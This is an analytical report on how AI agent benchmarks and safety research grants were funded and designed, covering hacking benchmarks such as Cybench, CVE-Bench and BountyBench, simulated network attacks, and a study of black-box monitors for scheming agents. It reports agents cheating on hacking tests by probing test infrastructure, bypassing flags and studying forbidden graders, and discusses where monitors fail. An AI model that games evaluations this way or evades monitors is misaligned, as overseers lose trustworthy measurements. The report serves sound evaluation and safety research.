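The Center for Open Science, a nonprofit, leads a project on whether LLMs can evaluate, replicate and conduct scientific research. Wu, of Old Dominion University, announced his part in the project in *Whether LLM agents can evaluate, replicate, and independently conduct the research process* (2024). The other partners are Pennsylvania State University and Notre Dame. One planned test was whether LLMs can tell if a claim is true.

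The three abilities in this project are each harder to score than the last. If people have already repeated a study, testers can compare an agent's verdict on the study's claim with the result of the repeat. When an agent replicates a study itself, it can aim to match the original result, but a failure to match may be due to a flaw in the original study. New research has no known answer to check against, so experts have to judge whether the work is sound and worth doing.

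Foerster's project at Oxford was narrower. Its agents were to replicate results from papers in computational science and engineering. An agent can do this work entirely on a computer, without a laboratory or people to carry out its instructions. But the paper usually contains the result, so the scorer has to confirm that the agent computed it rather than copied it.

CORE-Bench, a related benchmark from Princeton by Kapoor, Narayanan and three others, tests agents on computational reproducibility (Kapoor, 2025). This means running a study's own code and data to see whether they give the published results. It is generally a more limited task than replication, in which the agent may have to write the code or collect the data itself.

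Narayanan's grant was for a benchmark of AI research and development, and Open Philanthropy did not mention CORE-Bench in its notice. CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published results, overlaps with that subject because AI researchers often begin by getting someone else's code to run. But an agent could reproduce every published result without being able to improve on any of them, so CORE-Bench alone would not meet the purpose of the grant.

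### Speeding up AI research

The Algorithmic Research Group and Matthew Kenney received separate grants for the same stated purpose of measuring how far agents can accelerate AI research and development. The group had received support from Open Philanthropy in September 2023, before the call opened.

How much an agent speeds up research is harder to measure than how well it performs a task. Suppose an agent can write and debug the code for an experiment in an hour, where a researcher needs a day, but the experiment then takes a month to run on the laboratory's computers. A benchmark of coding tasks would show a large improvement, but the project would finish less than a day sooner. To estimate the speedup, testers also need to know which steps slow researchers down and how much checking the agent's work needs.

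The Boston University project instead aimed to test agents on academic machine-learning research. Tramèr's much smaller project at ETH Zürich focused on one specialised research task, in which an agent reads about a published defence against attacks and tries to design an attack that defeats it. This resembles the jailbreak tests that Open Philanthropy excluded, except that the agent is the attacker and not the target, so a high score shows an ability rather than a weakness.

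### Machine-generated research ideas

Hashimoto's grant at Stanford paid for a large experiment on coming up with research ideas. Open Philanthropy's notice did not name a paper, but the subject, scale and leader match *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, September 2024). Si, Yang and Hashimoto recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science concerned with human language. They described their study as the first head-to-head comparison of its kind and designed it to control for other differences that could affect the ratings.

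In a study described in Weights & Biases' *Can LLM's generate good research ideas?*, expert reviewers compared three sets of ideas without knowing their source: ideas written by human researchers, ideas generated by an LLM agent, and the agent's ideas reranked by a human expert. The third set helps show whether an agent can produce good ideas but not pick them out from many bad ones.

Reviewers in such studies had sometimes judged LLM ideas to be more novel than human experts' ideas. It is easy to read too much into this finding, because a reviewer who sees only a proposal has to guess whether the method will work. An idea can also seem new because researchers who know the field would have seen why it fails and not proposed it.

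Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested this in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* by recruiting 43 expert researchers to carry out the ideas, which they assigned at random. If the researchers had chosen for themselves, their choices might have skewed the results, for example if the most skilled had picked the human ideas or everyone had avoided the difficult ones.

When Si and colleagues combined the review scores for the finished projects, human ideas scored higher than LLM ideas on many of the measures, reversing the earlier order. They concluded that the LLMs of the time were limited in generating effective ideas, and that it is hard to judge ideas without carrying them out. The study had only 43 researchers, so a few unusually successful or unlucky projects could have affected the averages, and the result applies only to LLMs available by June 2025. The conclusion about judging ideas is more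 durable, because a better model would not make a reviewer's first impression more reliable.

Together, the two studies make a stronger case for construct validity than LAB-Bench does. Research ideas matter because of the research they lead to, and the second study checked the first study's measure against that outcome.

An agent that reliably had better research ideas than experts could be very valuable to a laboratory with spare researchers and computers, but less valuable to one that already has more promising ideas than it can test.

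The studies work least well as a continuous scale for tracking progress. Reviewers can give graded scores, but each new model has to generate new ideas, and someone has to carry them out before the scores mean much. Open Philanthropy had said it would accept expensive tests and human judgement, but repeating an experiment with dozens of expert researchers for each new model would take so long that developers could release the next model before the results arrived.

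## Benchmarks of hacking ability

Work on hacking received about 40% of the money traced to the November 2023 call, probably because it suited the call's criteria unusually well. The tasks come from real jobs and crimes. A program can usually check whether an attack worked, for example by requiring a secret that only a successful intruder could have read. The potential harm is also clear, because an agent that reliably broke into widely used software could do damage as soon as someone misused it.

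Governments also wanted these tests. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) cited the US executive order on AI of October 2023, which listed cybersecurity among the main risks of AI and urged more work on benchmarks to measure that risk. Researchers also had ready-made tasks, because hackers hold competitions every year and some organisers publish their challenges with solutions.

### Cybench

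In a capture-the-flag competition, teams get programs with deliberate weaknesses, or files with hidden information, and have to recover a secret string called a flag. Cybench, which Percy Liang's group at Stanford released in August 2024, consists of 40 challenges from four professional-level competitions. Earlier benchmarks used challenges from contests for school and university students. The group chose only challenges from 2022 to 2024, so that models would be less likely to have seen the solutions in training.

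Sixteen of Cybench's 40 challenges concern cryptography, eight concern web security and six involve working out what a compiled program does. Only two are in the exploitation category, where the aim is to take control of running software, so a Cybench score reflects skill at breaking ciphers far more than skill at exploitation.

The agent gets a description of the challenge, some files and a Linux machine with security tools. If the challenge involves a server, the agent can read a copy of the server's files, but the copy contains a dummy flag, so the agent has to attack the live server to get the real one. A program compares the agent's answer with the flag and awards one point or none.

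This kind of scoring fails if the agent can reach the flag some other way. Zhang and colleagues read their agent's runs and found two cases where it had, once by entering the server's machine directly and once by using data left over from the set-up. They closed both gaps. They also wrote a solution script for every challenge and ran it automatically to confirm that the challenge was solvable.

Agents earn partial credit by answering subtasks, which are questions that lead them through a challenge. The answer to the last one is the flag. In one challenge about a login page, the agent has to identify the file that contains the account details, then the file that contains the flaw. It then answers two questions about the flaw itself and, for the fifth, gives the flag. GPT-4o answered four of the five correctly in one run, including the last.

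Zhang and colleagues reported three scores for each model. The unguided score is the share of challenges it solves without subtasks. The subtask score is the average share of subtask questions it answers correctly, which was 0.8 for that GPT-4o run. The subtask-guided score counts only the final question, after the agent has worked through the others. Because the questions reveal where to look, neither guided score shows that an agent could have found the steps without help.

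In the 2024 tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best unguided score, solving seven of 40 challenges (17.5%). GPT-4o solved 12.5%. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 10% but had the highest subtask score, 46.8%, so it could do many of the steps but often could not combine them into a full solution.

These were low estimates of what the models could do. The agent had one attempt of 15 turns at each challenge and kept only its last three turns in memory. When Zhang and colleagues allowed three attempts and gave the agent a live terminal, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose to 20%. GPT-4o scored 10%, compared with 17.5% for three attempts with the simpler scaffold. It often omitted the character needed to make the terminal run its commands. The UK and US AI safety institutes later measured 26.5% for a newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using a different scaffold and up to 100 turns.

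### First-solve time as a scale

Cybench ranks its challenges by first-solve time, the time the fastest human team took in the competition. Zhang and colleagues chose challenges whose times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes and increase fairly smoothly on a logarithmic scale. In their 2024 tests without guidance, 73% of the challenges with times of 11 minutes or less were solved by at least one model, and no model solved a challenge with a longer time. When the UK and US institutes tested the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it solved one with a first-solve time of 75 minutes.

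In a hypothetical set of five tasks, each task took the fastest team four times as long as the one before. These times can place the tasks on a scale of difficulty if each task is weighted by the base-2 logarithm of its time in minutes. Zhang and colleagues tried this weighting in an appendix.

| First-solve time | Weight | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 1 | Solved | Solved |
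| 8 minutes | 3 | Solved | Solved |
| 32 minutes | 5 | Failed | Solved |
| 128 minutes | 7 | Failed | Failed |
| 512 minutes | 9 | Failed | Failed |
| Unweighted score | | 40% | 60% |
| Weighted score | | 16% | 36% |

The weights add up to 25, so agent A scores 4 out of 25 and agent B scores 9. Agent B's extra success raises the limit from an 8-minute task to a 32-minute one, and the next improvement to look for is solving a task of about two hours. Without the times, a rise from 40% to 60% could mean that agent B had solved a slightly harder task or a much harder one.

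On the real benchmark, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B each solved three challenges. Gemini's weighted score was higher, at 3.76% compared with 3.05%, because the challenges it solved had taken people longer. Otherwise the weighting hardly changed the order of the models.

The scale is less exact than it looks. Even the unit of time affects the score. If the times in the example were in seconds, agent A's weighted score would be 29% instead of 16%, because the logarithms of larger numbers are proportionally closer together.

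The human times are also unusual. The largest of the four competitions, run by the company Hack The Box, had 4,493 teams, so its fastest time is a poor guide to how long an ordinary professional would need. Hack The Box did not publish first-solve times, so for each challenge Zhang and colleagues used the earliest solve among the eight teams that completed every challenge, counted from the start of the competition. That figure includes any time the team first spent on other challenges, so an easy challenge that all eight left until late would look hard.

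One first-solve time is partly a guess. The organisers of a Hong Kong competition announced the first solves of the login-page challenge 4 hours and 52 minutes after the start. Some challenges had been released four hours into the competition, but nobody had recorded which. Zhang and colleagues assumed that this was one of them, because the organisers had labelled it easy, and recorded its time as 52 minutes. It was the hardest challenge that any model solved with subtasks in the main tests, so GPT-4o's apparent 52-minute limit depends on that assumption.

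Difficulty for people is also an imperfect guide to difficulty for models. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives results for four openly available models, which solved between seven and eleven of the 40 challenges with ten attempts at each. Some did better on challenges that Cybench labels hard than on those it labels medium. A challenge may take a person a long time because it involves a lot of tedious reading, which a model can do quickly.

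### Saturation in 2026

*Every Model Cheats* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved nearly all of Cybench and that Anthropic called the benchmark saturated in the model's system card (the safety report that accompanies a release). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) is dated February 2026, eighteen months after Cybench came out.

Accounts of the exact score differ. AI World reported that Opus 4.6 reached about 100% when it had 30 attempts at each challenge, and that Claude Mythos Preview was the first to reach 100% on single attempts. Anthropic's table for Mythos Preview lists both models at 100% on single attempts, with 30 trials per challenge for Opus 4.6. AI World's account would mean that Opus 4.6 solved almost every challenge at least once, and Anthropic's would mean that it succeeded on almost every attempt. Anthropic published the Mythos Preview figures on 7 April 2026, and R&D World's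 *Benchmark Snapshot* (2026) noted that nobody had independently verified them.

The 2024 and 2026 scores are not directly comparable, since developers changed the set of challenges as well as the scaffold. Anthropic used 35 of the 40 challenges because of limits on its infrastructure. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) used a 39-challenge version from the UK institute's public collection of tests. *CT0* (2026), a paper on small models for security work, gives results on 33, of which GPT-5.5 solved 27 within three attempts. These differences are too small to explain a rise from under 20% to nearly 100%.

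Cheating is a more serious reason to doubt the scores. *Every Model Cheats* tested 22 models on hacking tasks, and 21 of them cheated when their instructions did not warn against it, for example by searching the web or probing the test's infrastructure. Developers mostly reported their hacking scores without checking for cheating. Anthropic removed cheated runs from Opus 4.7's software engineering scores but did not apply the same check to its hacking scores. Cybench is especially vulnerable because the competition organisers put detailed solutions online, and models trained since 2024 may have memorised them.

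Cybench is still useful for testing weaker models. *CT0* scored each of the benchmark's 171 subtasks separately, with one attempt and a small budget, and the best model it compared got 56.1%.

In a later call on its website, Coefficient Giving described Cybench as a test of a precursor to catastrophic hacking ability. Cybench does not directly test the more worrying ability to discover the kind of unknown flaw that only elite hackers find, so even a perfect score would not show whether an agent has it.

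### CVE-Bench

Daniel Kang's group at the University of Illinois used flaws from real software instead of competition puzzles. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) draws on 40 entries from the US government's National Vulnerability Database, which identifies each publicly known flaw by a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. The flaws all have severity ratings of at least 9 out of 10 and affect free, open-source web applications such as online shops, mail servers and WordPress plugins. Setting up one vulnerable application and reproducing an attack on it took a person between 5 and 24 hours.

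CVE-Bench uses a grading program beside each application instead of flags. The program checks for any of eight kinds of damage, including a site that stops responding, a stolen file, an altered database and an unauthorised login as administrator. In the zero-day setting, the agent gets no information about the flaw. In the one-day setting, it gets the public description, like an attacker who reads about a flaw before every user has installed the fix.

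A success on CVE-Bench shows that an agent damaged the application, but not necessarily that it could exploit the critical flaw for which the team selected that application, because the benchmark accepts any of eight results. AutoGPT, a general-purpose scaffold running GPT-4o, did better over five attempts without descriptions of the flaws than with them. Zhu and colleagues read its logs and found that, without a description, it had discovered flaws that were easier to exploit than the ones described.

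The best zero-day score in March 2025 was 13%. Zhu and colleagues gave the best one-day score as 13% in their introduction but 25% in their results. *CyberEvolver* (2026), a paper on hacking agents, lists the one-day score as 12.5% (five of 40 flaws), which is consistent with the lower figure.

The Cybench scaffold exploited only 2.5% of the flaws, even with the descriptions and five attempts. Zhu and colleagues attributed this to the scaffold being designed for puzzles with one clear target, whereas a real application has many places to look. Agents often gave up before trying every option, and some wasted turns studying the grading program, which the rules put off limits.

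By February 2026 OpenAI was reporting 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex, according to *CyberEvolver*. The *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), which also collects scores for leading non-Indian models, lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 93%. With 40 flaws in the set, a score of 93% leaves about three to distinguish the best systems.

The 90% score is from the first version of CVE-Bench. An audit found problems with how that version judged success, and the developers corrected them in version 2.0. In version 2.1.0 they also made one success condition stricter, so that planting a file on the server no longer counts unless the agent can run code there. The rise since 2025 is too large for these problems to explain easily, but the exact 2026 scores are less certain.

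### BountyBench

Liang's group followed Cybench with *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), which covers defence as well as attack. Many companies pay outsiders a bounty for reporting a flaw in their software. *BountyBench* rebuilds 25 real systems containing 40 flaws that had earned bounties of between $10 and $30,485. Each flaw yields three tasks: finding, exploiting and patching it.

One of the systems is Lunary, a platform for AI developers that has paying customers. Its code let one user delete another user's project because it never checked for permission. In the Detect task, the agent has to find a weakness and submit a script that demonstrates it. The agent gets the code, a running copy of the platform and two accounts, but no hint that this flaw exists.

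The scorer runs that script on the current version and then on copies in which the team has fixed a known flaw. If the script works on the current version but fails on a fixed copy, the agent must have used the flaw fixed in that copy. This avoids the ambiguity in CVE-Bench about which flaw an agent exploited. However, an agent usually gets no credit for a flaw that the team did not know about, unless its script causes visible damage such as crashing the server.

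In the second task (Exploit), the agent reads the full bounty report and must produce a working attack. In the third (Patch), it changes the code, and the scorer checks that the known attack now fails and that the software still passes its tests. Those tests can miss faults, so a patch that passes may still break another part of the program.

Zhang and colleagues tested eight agents in 2025, with up to three attempts per task. They ran two of the models in both a company's coding product and their own simpler scaffold, so comparing the scores shows how much the scaffold mattered.

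| Agent | Detect | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 in OpenAI's Codex CLI | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90% |
| o3 in the team's scaffold | 0% | 37.5% | 35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Anthropic's Claude Code | 5% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking mode) in the team's scaffold | 5% | 67.5% | 60% |

The products look much better at defence than attack, but this seems to be partly due to their scaffolds. When o3 moved to the simpler scaffold, its patching score fell from 90% to 35%. Zhang and colleagues suggested that the products' tools for reading and editing code help with patches and do little for attacks. The agent that used o3 in Codex CLI also refused to continue in 14.1% of cases, so its attack scores partly reflect its refusals.

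Bounties show roughly how much each success is worth. Claude Code and OpenAI's o4-mini in Codex CLI each found two flaws, but o4-mini's were worth $2,400 and Claude Code's $1,350. Two agents patched 90% of the flaws, but no agent earned the largest single bounty, $30,485, which was more than any agent's total for either finding or patching.

Zhang and colleagues also reported that the agents completed $69,508 worth of patches. That figure adds up all eight agents' earnings and counts a bounty once for each agent that earned it, so it is not what a company would have paid. Bounties also measure harm poorly, since they reflect what a company chose to pay for a report, not what an attacker could have done with the flaw.

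BountyBench creates its own continuous scale by varying how much testers tell the agent about a flaw: nothing, its general category, the category and the report's title, or the whole report. Giving agents only the category raised the value of the flaws they found from $9,700 to $18,705. Once agents always succeed with the full report, testers can withhold more of it and keep using the same 40 flaws. This makes the benchmark harder to saturate than Cybench, as long as models have not learned the reports in training. The risk that they had was small in 2025, because 85% of the flaws had become public in 2024 or 2025, but it grows with each new model.

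### Which grants paid for them

The Stanford group thanked Open Philanthropy for funding both Cybench and BountyBench, and the funder counts Cybench among the benchmarks from its 2023 call. However, the grant probably did not start Cybench. According to Good Ventures, Liang's group was awarded the grant in July 2024, a month before Cybench came out with 40 finished challenges, so the group must have done much of the work before the award. BountyBench came out ten months after the award and fits the grant's purpose of measuring cyberoffence, though Zhang and colleagues don't specify which grant they used.

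Zhu and colleagues credited Open Philanthropy and the Schmidt Sciences Foundation with part of the funding for CVE-Bench, and thanked the US AI Safety Institute for helping to develop it. The benchmark's subject matches Open Philanthropy's grant to Kang for measuring how well agents perform hacking tasks. Good Ventures dates his two-year follow-up grant to April 2025, a month after the paper.

The notices for the other three hacking grants, to New York University, the University of Maryland and Straumli, describe plans and name no finished benchmark. New York University was to partner with New Foundry, and the Maryland team had two years for its project. The NYU CTF Dataset is a separate work. It came out in June 2024, before New York University received its grant, and none of the grant's three leaders is among its authors.

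### Simulated networks

Cybench, CVE-Bench and BountyBench consist of separate tasks, so failing one doesn't affect an agent's chances on the next. A real intruder usually has to get through several stages, each of which depends on the one before. The UK AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, tests agents on this kind of multi-stage attack using cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of many machines.

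*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a hacking benchmark called The Last Ones. The agent must get through a company's network and copy data from a protected internal database. The attack has 32 steps in nine groups, and the agent gets credit for each group it completes. A run can use up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), far more than would fit in the 15 short turns allowed in the first Cybench tests.

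Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that GPT-5.5 completed all 32 steps of one cyber range in two of ten attempts. Only Mythos Preview had finished that range before. No model had completed Cooling Tower, a second range, which simulates an industrial control system.

The same institute also runs its own capture-the-flag tasks. GPT-5.5 solved 99% of those at practitioner level and 71.4% of those at expert level, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Mythos Preview solved 68.6% of the expert tasks, which is too close to GPT-5.5's score to show which model was better. GPT-5.4 solved only 52.4%, so a set of separate tasks can still distinguish between most leading models if the tasks are hard enough.

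The success rate is lower on the range partly because an agent has to complete many steps in a row. If an agent had a 95% chance of getting through each of 32 steps and could not retry, it would complete the whole chain only 19% of the time. Real agents can retry, and some steps are much harder than others, but the calculation shows how an agent can score well on separate tasks and still often fail at a long attack. An agent on a range also has to decide what to do next and keep track of what it has learned. Subtasks and bounty reports reduce the need for both.

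A range measures an agent's ability less well than a set of separate tasks does. The Last Ones is a single scenario, so an agent might do well because the network happens to suit it. Ten attempts are also too few for a precise estimate, since two successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. Forty separate tasks cover more kinds of software and skill, and when an agent fails one, researchers can tell more easily what it could not do.

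The institute acknowledged that its ranges lack some of the protections of real networks, and Cybench has no defenders at all. Completing The Last Ones shows that an agent can carry out a long attack on a poorly defended network, but not that it could do the same while security staff were watching for it and shutting down the machines it had entered.

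## Calls from AI companies and their joint fund, 2023–2026

AI companies began paying outsiders to study agents in December 2023, when OpenAI opened a small grant programme five weeks after Open Philanthropy's benchmark call. Anthropic and Meta followed in the summer of 2024, and a fund supported by several companies and foundations published a call for proposals on agents that December.

### OpenAI's grants for research on running agents safely

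OpenAI's *Research into Agentic AI Systems* (2023) programme offered grants of $10,000 to $100,000 for projects lasting three to eight months. Its largest grants were a third of the smallest that Open Philanthropy expected to make. OpenAI was offering far more at the time, up to $2 million, for research on how people could steer and trust AI systems much smarter than themselves, according to UMBC's *OpenAI research grants*, a university notice about both programmes.

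OpenAI mostly asked how to keep agents safe once they are in use, whereas Open Philanthropy had asked what agents could do. OpenAI took its questions from a white paper by its own staff, *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues). The paper proposed some safety practices for agents and listed what researchers would have to find out before these could become firm rules.

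OpenAI asked for research on how to use AI agents safely. For example, a small company that wants an agent to pay its invoices needs to know whether the agent is reliable enough, which payments a person should approve, and what that person must see to make a sensible decision. OpenAI also asked how the agent should behave by default, how to monitor it automatically, and how to make its reasoning visible while checking that this was the reasoning it really used. The remaining topics were how a supplier who receives a message from the agent can verify whose agent it is, and how someone can stop the agent partway through a series of actions without leaving the accounts in disorder.

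OpenAI preferred work that could influence agents within about a year. It also accepted proposals on indirect effects, such as job losses and people relying too heavily on agents. Applications closed on 20 January 2024. OpenAI named no recipients on the programme's page, so readers can't use it to judge what the grants produced. The white paper had a clearer influence, because the companies' joint fund listed it as relevant reading in its own call on agents a year later.

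### Tests for Anthropic's safety policy and Meta's assistant

Anthropic needed ways to measure the abilities that trigger stronger safeguards under its responsible scaling policy. In July 2024 it offered to pay outside organisations to build suitable tests, in Anthropic's *A new initiative for developing third-party model evaluations*. Several of the abilities it named are abilities of agents:

- carrying out cyberattacks at the level of sophisticated attackers, including finding flaws, writing exploits and moving from one machine to others on the network
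- doing AI research and development as well as a junior, median or expert research engineer
- replicating itself, which could involve acquiring money and computing power or stealing its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

Anthropic also published ten principles for a good evaluation. The tasks should be hard enough to matter for the higher safety levels and absent from the model's training data. The evaluation should run efficiently and automatically, contain many tasks where possible, and go beyond multiple choice. Subject experts should write or review it, and developers should compare the model's score with experts' scores. Developers should start with one to five tasks and read what the model does before building more, and they should document the evaluation well enough for others to reproduce it. The evaluation should also rest on a realistic account of how harm would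 happen.

The last principle resembles Open Philanthropy's demand for consequential tasks. Anthropic wanted a high score to convince experts that a model could cause a major incident. It admitted that when models had scored well, experts had mostly decided that the test was too easy for the result to worry them. They may have been right each time, but a safety policy cannot depend on tests that people reinterpret after seeing the score. The developer and the experts would need to agree beforehand which result would call for stronger safeguards.

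Anthropic wanted many inexpensive tasks, while Open Philanthropy would accept ten or twenty expensive ones graded by people. Other things being equal, Anthropic preferred 1,000 or 10,000 tasks to 100. The difference makes sense if a developer has to repeat its tests for every new model. Anthropic also asked for hacking challenges without public solutions, a condition that Cybench, released a month later, did not meet.

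Anthropic reviewed proposals as they arrived and offered successful applicants advice from its specialists. It did not state a budget or name recipients when it announced the initiative, so the announcement does not link any particular agent benchmark to Anthropic's funding.

Meta's *Large Language Model (LLM) Evaluation Research Grant* opened on 9 August 2024 and offered up to four awards of $200,000 to university faculty for one-year projects. Agents were one of three subjects, alongside complex reasoning and emotional and social intelligence. Meta, which had just put its Llama 3 model into its assistant, asked for ways to measure how well agents complete tasks that users care about on websites, on desktop computers and in apps, but did not ask for tests of dangerous abilities.

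Only two of the four finalists had projects about agents or interactive work. Saikat Dutta of Cornell proposed CodeArena, an interactive benchmark in which models fix bugs, respond to code reviews, write tests and translate software between programming languages. Georgia Gkioxari of the California Institute of Technology planned to use agents to improve how models reason about images and space. Her project sounds more like a new agent design than a test of agents, and Open Philanthropy had excluded such designs from its call. The other two finalists worked on regional knowledge in more than 100 languages and on logical and legal reasoning.

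### The AI Safety Fund

The largest of these efforts came from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In October 2023 the four companies announced a fund of more than $10 million for AI safety research, in the Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*. Part of the money came from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Jaan Tallinn (a co-founder of Skype). The companies presented the fund as a way of keeping a promise they had made to the White House earlier that year to make it easier for outsiders to find and report weaknesses in their systems.

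The fund invited researchers to apply for its first grants instead of holding an open competition, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* (April 2024). Twelve recipients shared $4 million, according to the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), which describes two of the results. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, wrote 322 questions about practical problems in virus research, and Nemesys Insights wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial weapons. Both sets test a model's knowledge and its ability to explain it, without requiring the model to act.

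The fund turned to agents in its next round. AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024), titled "AI Agent Verification and Evaluation", opened on 16 December 2024 and closed on 31 January 2025. Universities, nonprofits, independent researchers and companies with a social mission could apply for up to $500,000 and had to finish their projects within a year. The fund ran separate calls on cybersecurity and biosecurity. AI Safety Fund's *AISF Biosecurity RFP* offered up to $600,000.

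The call's first subject was identity. An operator could sign an agent's messages with a secret digital key, so that a bank could check who was behind a payment request. But a valid signature doesn't show that the agent is still behaving as its operator intended, because someone may have altered it or taken it over. The fund therefore wanted researchers to combine cryptographic identities with ways of spotting unusual behaviour, and to develop records of who had changed an agent and with what authority.

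It also asked for ways to test how agents respond to new situations, whether their behaviour stays stable over time, and whether AI systems can help people supervise other AI systems. The last topic, watermarks and other labels for AI-generated media, had little to do with agents.

Every project had to concern deployed versions of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems. This kept the research relevant to products people were using. But the fund would not pay for testing models before their public release, so customers would already have access to any dangerous ability a grantee discovered.

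### The 2025 grantees

Applicants then waited more than nine months. The Frontier Model Forum made the awards in November 2025 and published them on 11 December. Open Philanthropy had aimed to pay successful applicants within about three months. During the delay, the organisation that ran the fund announced that it was shutting down.

Eleven recipients shared more than $5.2 million, an average of about $473,000. The fund had received over 100 proposals across its calls, so roughly one in ten succeeded. The Forum did not match the grants to the calls in the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, but five of the eleven titles refer to agents:

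- Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, is building monitors for agents.
- SecureBio is testing whether agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm.
- The University of Illinois, where researchers built CVE-Bench, is evaluating the hacking risks of agents that can operate a computer.
- The Institute for Decentralized AI is working on oversight of networks of many agents.
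- The University of Toronto is studying the role of sanctions in regulating groups of LLM agents.

The last two belong to multi-agent safety, the study of risks that arise when many agents interact, which was not a heading in the December call. None of the eleven titles mentions identity or authentication, although the fund had put them first. The round appears to have produced more work on agents' behavior than on proving who they belong to, but titles reveal little about a project's content, and the work on networks of agents may include some way of identifying them.

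FutureHouse also received a grant, for benchmarks of experimental design. It already had the largest grant from Open Philanthropy's benchmark call.

### Monitors for agents

Apollo's grant was for "black box scheming monitors". Scheming means covertly pursuing goals the developers did not intend while appearing to cooperate. A black-box monitor is a second model that checks the agent's visible actions for signs of scheming, without access to the agent's internals.

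Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026) built monitors of this kind in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*. One of the four researchers, Marius Hobbhahn, runs Apollo. Two others were at MATS Research, a mentoring programme, and the fourth was independent. Their subject matches the grant, and an earlier write-up of preliminary results, *Building Black-box Scheming Monitors*, has almost the same title as the grant. A connection is plausible, but this does not establish that the fund paid for the research.

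Each monitor is a model with a prompt. It reads the user's messages, the agent's actions and the results, then gives a suspicion score from 1 to 10. Storf and colleagues removed the agent's written reasoning because it may be unreadable or may not reflect how the agent reached its decision.

To choose good prompts, they needed examples of scheming, which current models rarely produce on their own. They used two methods to generate 2,000 artificial transcripts, half of them innocent. In the first, one model wrote a whole transcript and revised it after another model judged how realistic it looked. In the second, one model played an agent with a secret goal while another simulated the computer the agent was using.

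They then tested the monitors on 7,500 runs in which agents had used real software in closed environments. The agents ran on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. In half the runs, the agent had secret instructions to do something harmful alongside its main task. For example, an agent asked to add online storage might also create a hidden administrator account. A program checked whether the harmful action had worked, so the labels did not depend on another model's output.

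Monitors chosen with the artificial transcripts could still detect scheming in the more realistic runs. Trying a range of simple prompts worked as well as much heavier automated optimisation. Further tuning overfitted the prompts to the artificial data and did not improve test results, which suggests that more work on prompts alone will not improve monitors much.

The test was easier than real monitoring in one important respect, because half of its runs contained scheming, which Storf and colleagues expect to be rare in practice. If one run in 10,000 involved scheming, a monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of innocent runs would raise about 100 false alarms for each real case. The researchers therefore concentrated on low false-alarm rates, but the range they highlighted went up to 20%, which would overwhelm human reviewers in this example. They also left out the roughly 49% of runs with secret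 instructions in which the agent did not complete the harmful task, whether or not it had tried. The results therefore don't show how well the monitors would catch an unsuccessful attempt, which in practice could be the best warning a company gets. Because the agents were following instructions to misbehave, the study also cannot show how often any of the three models would scheme without them.

### Developers paying for tests of their own products

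Research on a company's products is open to suspicion when the company pays for it. The funding can influence the research even if nobody falsifies a result, because a developer that chooses the questions can avoid those with embarrassing answers, and researchers who hope for another grant have a reason to soften their criticism.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta ran their own programmes. OpenAI judged applicants partly on how well they fitted its mission, and Meta rated the proposals it received. The AI Safety Fund initially had more protection from its funders' influence. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, administered it through its affiliate Meridian Prime. In the December 2024 call, the fund described itself as "independent of its funders" and promised that criticism of them would not rule out a grant. It had given the same assurance in its *AISF Cybersecurity RFP* (2024). Applicants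 also had to be eligible under a conflict-of-interest policy.

The companies kept some influence despite these safeguards. The advisory committee included experts from AI companies alongside independent experts and experienced grantmakers. Meridian Institute, the fund's administrator, said in *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023) that it would draw on the expertise of the Forum's member companies. Developers are worth consulting because they know things about their models that outsiders don't, but they also have an interest in the outcome.

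The AI Safety Fund became less independent of AI companies in 2025. An earlier version of the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page described the fund as "administered independently by Meridian Prime". After Meridian announced in June 2025 that it would close, the fund was taken over by the Forum, whose six board members work for Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Applicants who won grants in the January 2025 round had therefore applied to a fund with an outside administrator but received their money from the Forum. The Forum said it had used a rigorous review process but did not name the reviewers in its announcement.

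The list of grants gives some reason to think the donors wanted more than reassurance. A company that wanted flattering results would have little reason to pay for tests of whether its agents can help cause mass harm or break into computers. The fund also asked applicants to plan for outside feedback and to publish openly unless publication would be dangerous, which makes unwelcome results harder to suppress. But the companies already discuss the risks of mass harm and computer break-ins in their own safety policies. They could have more influence over which subjects get a call at all, which a list of funded projects cannot show.

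The promise to consider critics also did not include protection for critical findings. In a later call, for research on teenagers' development, OpenAI (2026) did make it a criterion that a project could produce trustworthy results whether or not those results favoured AI providers. It still used a panel of its own experts and advisers to choose the projects, and said it might prefer research involving ChatGPT.

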